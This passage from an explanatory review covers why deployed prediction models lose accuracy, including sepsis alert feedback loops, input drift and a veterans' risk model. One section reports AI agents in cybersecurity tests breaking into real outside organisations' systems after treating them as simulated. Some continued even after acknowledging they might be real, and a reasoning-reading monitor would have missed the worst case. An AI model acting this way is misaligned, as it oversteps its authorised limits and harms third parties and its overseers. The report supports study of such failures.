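In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as septic only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both therefore makes its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but find it somewhat reassuring that the rate of sepsis did not change when the new model was introduced. However, alerts may have changed which patients got cultures without changing how many did. All four health systems had also used alerts from the old model, so the earlier rate may already have reflected the influence of alerts.

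Successful treatment has the opposite effect on measured accuracy. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If nobody acts on the flags, 40% of the flagged patients and 5% of the others get worse.

| What doctors do for flagged patients | Flagged patients who get worse | Others who get worse | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.70 |
| Give a treatment that cuts the risk to 5% | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.50 |
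| Withhold care, which raises the risk to 70% | 70 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.79 |

In the second row, the model has helped to prevent 35 cases, and its AUROC has fallen to chance level. In the third row, it has contributed to 30 extra cases, and its AUROC has risen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) identifies exactly which models can do harm while still predicting well after deployment, and notes that worse discrimination after deployment may be a sign that a model is helping.

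*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a possible case involving septic shock. A model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will drop dangerously within six hours, so doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure stays up. When somebody later compares predictions with outcomes, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Retraining it on those records could be dangerous, because the new version might learn that such patients rarely get worse and stop flagging them.

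Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, had already warned that deploying a tool can change practice and create feedback loops. In the notation used here, the treatment that an alert prompts is a hidden variable U. It changes P(Y | X) even if the inputs available at prediction time stay the same.

More labels do not solve this problem. A large random sample would give the correct AUROC for the second row but would not show what would have happened to the flagged patients without the alerts. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) discusses one solution, withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients and measuring accuracy on them. The ethical objection is that once doctors rely on a tool, withholding it may put those patients at risk.

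### Data that arrive late or not at all

Changes in hospital routines can also worsen a model's predictions by changing its inputs. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four unchanged models in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The table compares their validation results with those from the seventh month of use onwards. The calibration slope is 1 when a model spreads its predicted risks correctly, and below 1 when its predictions are too extreme and so exaggerate the differences in risk between patients.

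| What the model predicts | AUROC, before and after | Calibration slope, before and after | Usual wait for labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 | 7–30 days |

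Calibration got worse first. During the first six months, the AUROC of the first two models fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes had already dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. Slopes tended to be lower when more inputs were missing or late, such as recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished forms. They were almost unrelated to changes in the patients' demographics.

Operators can see missing and late data at prediction time, so they could monitor both while waiting for labels. These signs indicate that the hospital's routines or software have changed, but they don't identify the change. The evidence that they cause the decline is limited. Two quantities that both drift steadily for two years will correlate whether or not one affects the other, and the study's adjustment for a straight-line time trend only partly solves this problem. All four systems are anonymous and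 belong to one organisation, so others would find the results hard to check.

Averages can also hide opposite changes in different groups. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) reports that moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered its AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older and raised it by 0.07 for younger patients. Shifts involving two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, lowered AUROC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases.

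### Fewer admissions but as many warnings

The US Veterans Health Administration forecasts which of its more than 5 million primary care patients will die or enter hospital within 90 days. It trained its model on data from 2016 and began using it in January 2019. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, checked the forecasts for each year from 2016 to 2020, counting the top tenth of patients as high-risk. The share of high-risk patients who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms.

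Many inputs had changed as well, including the number of office visits and the use of telehealth. Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that they associated with the drop, but this did not help. Their figures suggest why. The high-risk group is always a tenth of all patients, so

share of warnings that are right = share of cases caught × overall rate of cases / 0.10.

The model caught almost the same share of cases in the first year (48.4%) as in the last (47.8%), but the overall rate of deaths and admissions fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. If the model had still caught 48.4% of cases, the lower rate alone would have reduced the share of correct warnings to 14.4%. Nearly all of the drop in that share therefore came from issuing the same number of warnings when there were fewer cases to find. The model's AUROC was stable, meaning that it ranked patients about as well as before.

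The model's average predicted risk was 3.7% in both the first and the last year, so the inputs, at least as the model used them, did not reflect the lower rate.

Kolla and colleagues link the decline mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, but the timing only partly fits. The rate of deaths and admissions was 3.89% for patients scored in December 2018, 3.13% for those scored in December 2019 and 2.97% a year later. The largest fall had therefore appeared by the 90-day period that ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning in the United States. They also list better data and new diagnostic criteria among the general reasons such rates change, and changes of that kind may have contributed here.

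The false alarms also distorted a measure of care quality, the share of high-risk patients who had a palliative care visit. This share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, while among those who had a visit, the share who neither died nor entered hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels from Google searches. In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues calculated that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suspected that Google's changes to the search engine, such as suggesting further searches, had led people to make more health-related searches without being ill. The errors continued for about two years even though the labels, official figures on visits to doctors, were available within weeks. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

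### X-rays in the first wave of COVID-19

Inputs can also change sharply without much effect on measured accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier on about 239,000 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group had taken between 2016 and 2020. The test was retrospective and did not study a classifier in use. From March 2020, COVID-19 made a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage much more frequent, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. The classifier's average AUROC over 14 findings barely changed, although a statistical test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the first wave after a delay.

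That result doesn't show that the classifier was safe to use. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so failing to recognise it could not lower the score. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and its error rate may have changed as the reports began to describe a new disease. Averaging over many findings also makes changes in individual findings harder to detect. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for some individual findings changed more.

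The alarm was more sensitive to some changes in the patient population than to others. With 4,000 images per sample, it went off when the researchers replaced 5% of the images with those of patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when the new patients were over 65. With 500 images, it did not go off even when they replaced half of the sample with images of men. A small clinic might need months to collect enough X-rays.

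Kore and colleagues also describe how a change in the inputs can make the labels an operator collects unrepresentative. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of men and 25% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month because its patients were once 90% men. The measured error is 7%. If the mix reverses, the true error rises to 23%, but the monthly check still gives 7%. With an alarm on the inputs, the hospital would know to change its sample.

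### Agents that treated real systems as simulated

The decisive change was often missing from the inputs in the hospital cases, but it was clearly visible in the inputs in a group of incidents with AI agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The company later found a fourth incident. The models' instructions described a fictional target and stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

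Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines how the models handled the evidence. For the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, researchers showed separate copies of the model each output it had received from the systems it was using, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs came from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly judged only about 1% to be from real systems. It had described 72% as part of a simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

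The researchers then edited the record of the incident and let the model continue from there. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. It abandoned the plan in every run only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. A reminder of which systems the exercise covered stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next step, but 40% when given three steps earlier.

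Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model became much less likely to continue. An unreleased research model tested at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model stopped when it corrected this mistake, but in most reruns it continued.

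Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, then concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The measurements of the models' behaviour are stronger evidence than the explanations for it. The reruns used simulated responses, and other language models did much of the grading. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, though it has arranged for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

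The earliest incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of runs with internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated. Accuracy estimates based on a classifier's confidence have the same weakness, since they rely on the classifier being checked.

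Later tests do not settle how newer models would behave, because the one condition that mattered in the incidents was that the systems were real, and a safe test cannot use real systems. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

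### Which failures get recorded

These findings all come from reviews of old records. The Michigan study came three years after the release of Epic's first sepsis model, a published analysis of the veterans' case rate came more than five years after its largest fall, and the earliest agent incident took seven months to find. For a failure to be recorded, someone has to obtain labels, compare them with the predictions and publish the result. Hospitals and universities often do this, but a company whose recommendations have got worse has little reason to. A failure that leaves the inputs unchanged is hardly ever recorded if nobody collects the system's labels.

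Uneventful deployments are missing too, since few people write about a model that works as expected. In the review of Epic's tools, the model for predicting unplanned readmissions came close to the performance Epic reported, with an average AUROC of 0.70 in outside tests compared with Epic's 0.73. The hospital mortality model that Nguyen and colleagues followed after 2018 also lost little accuracy.

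Some studies are less exposed to this bias than others. Kolla and colleagues chose the veterans' model partly because it had long and complete records, not because it was known to have failed. Kopanitsa excluded systems that the organisation had retrained or given new thresholds, so the study omits any failures that staff repaired in these ways. None of these studies can show what share of deployed models fail.

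Even so, the cases agree with the comparison of photographs and census data. Models that read chest X-rays stayed accurate on findings that are visible in the image. Models that predict hospital admission or sepsis treatment had more trouble, and those events also depend on doctors, rules and circumstances outside the record. The scan-based model in Kopanitsa's study fits this explanation although it used images, because it predicted what would happen to patients over the next 30 days.

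The agent incidents resemble the simulator experiments in which robots reached for an object's usual place after it had moved. In both, the agents kept their skills and had the relevant information but did not act on it. Hospital records, unlike simulators, rarely isolate a single cause. For the veterans' model, arithmetic shows that a lower rate of deaths and admissions accounts for nearly all the extra false alarms, but the records do not show how much of the drop came from the pandemic, healthier patients or changes in how hospitals recorded cases.
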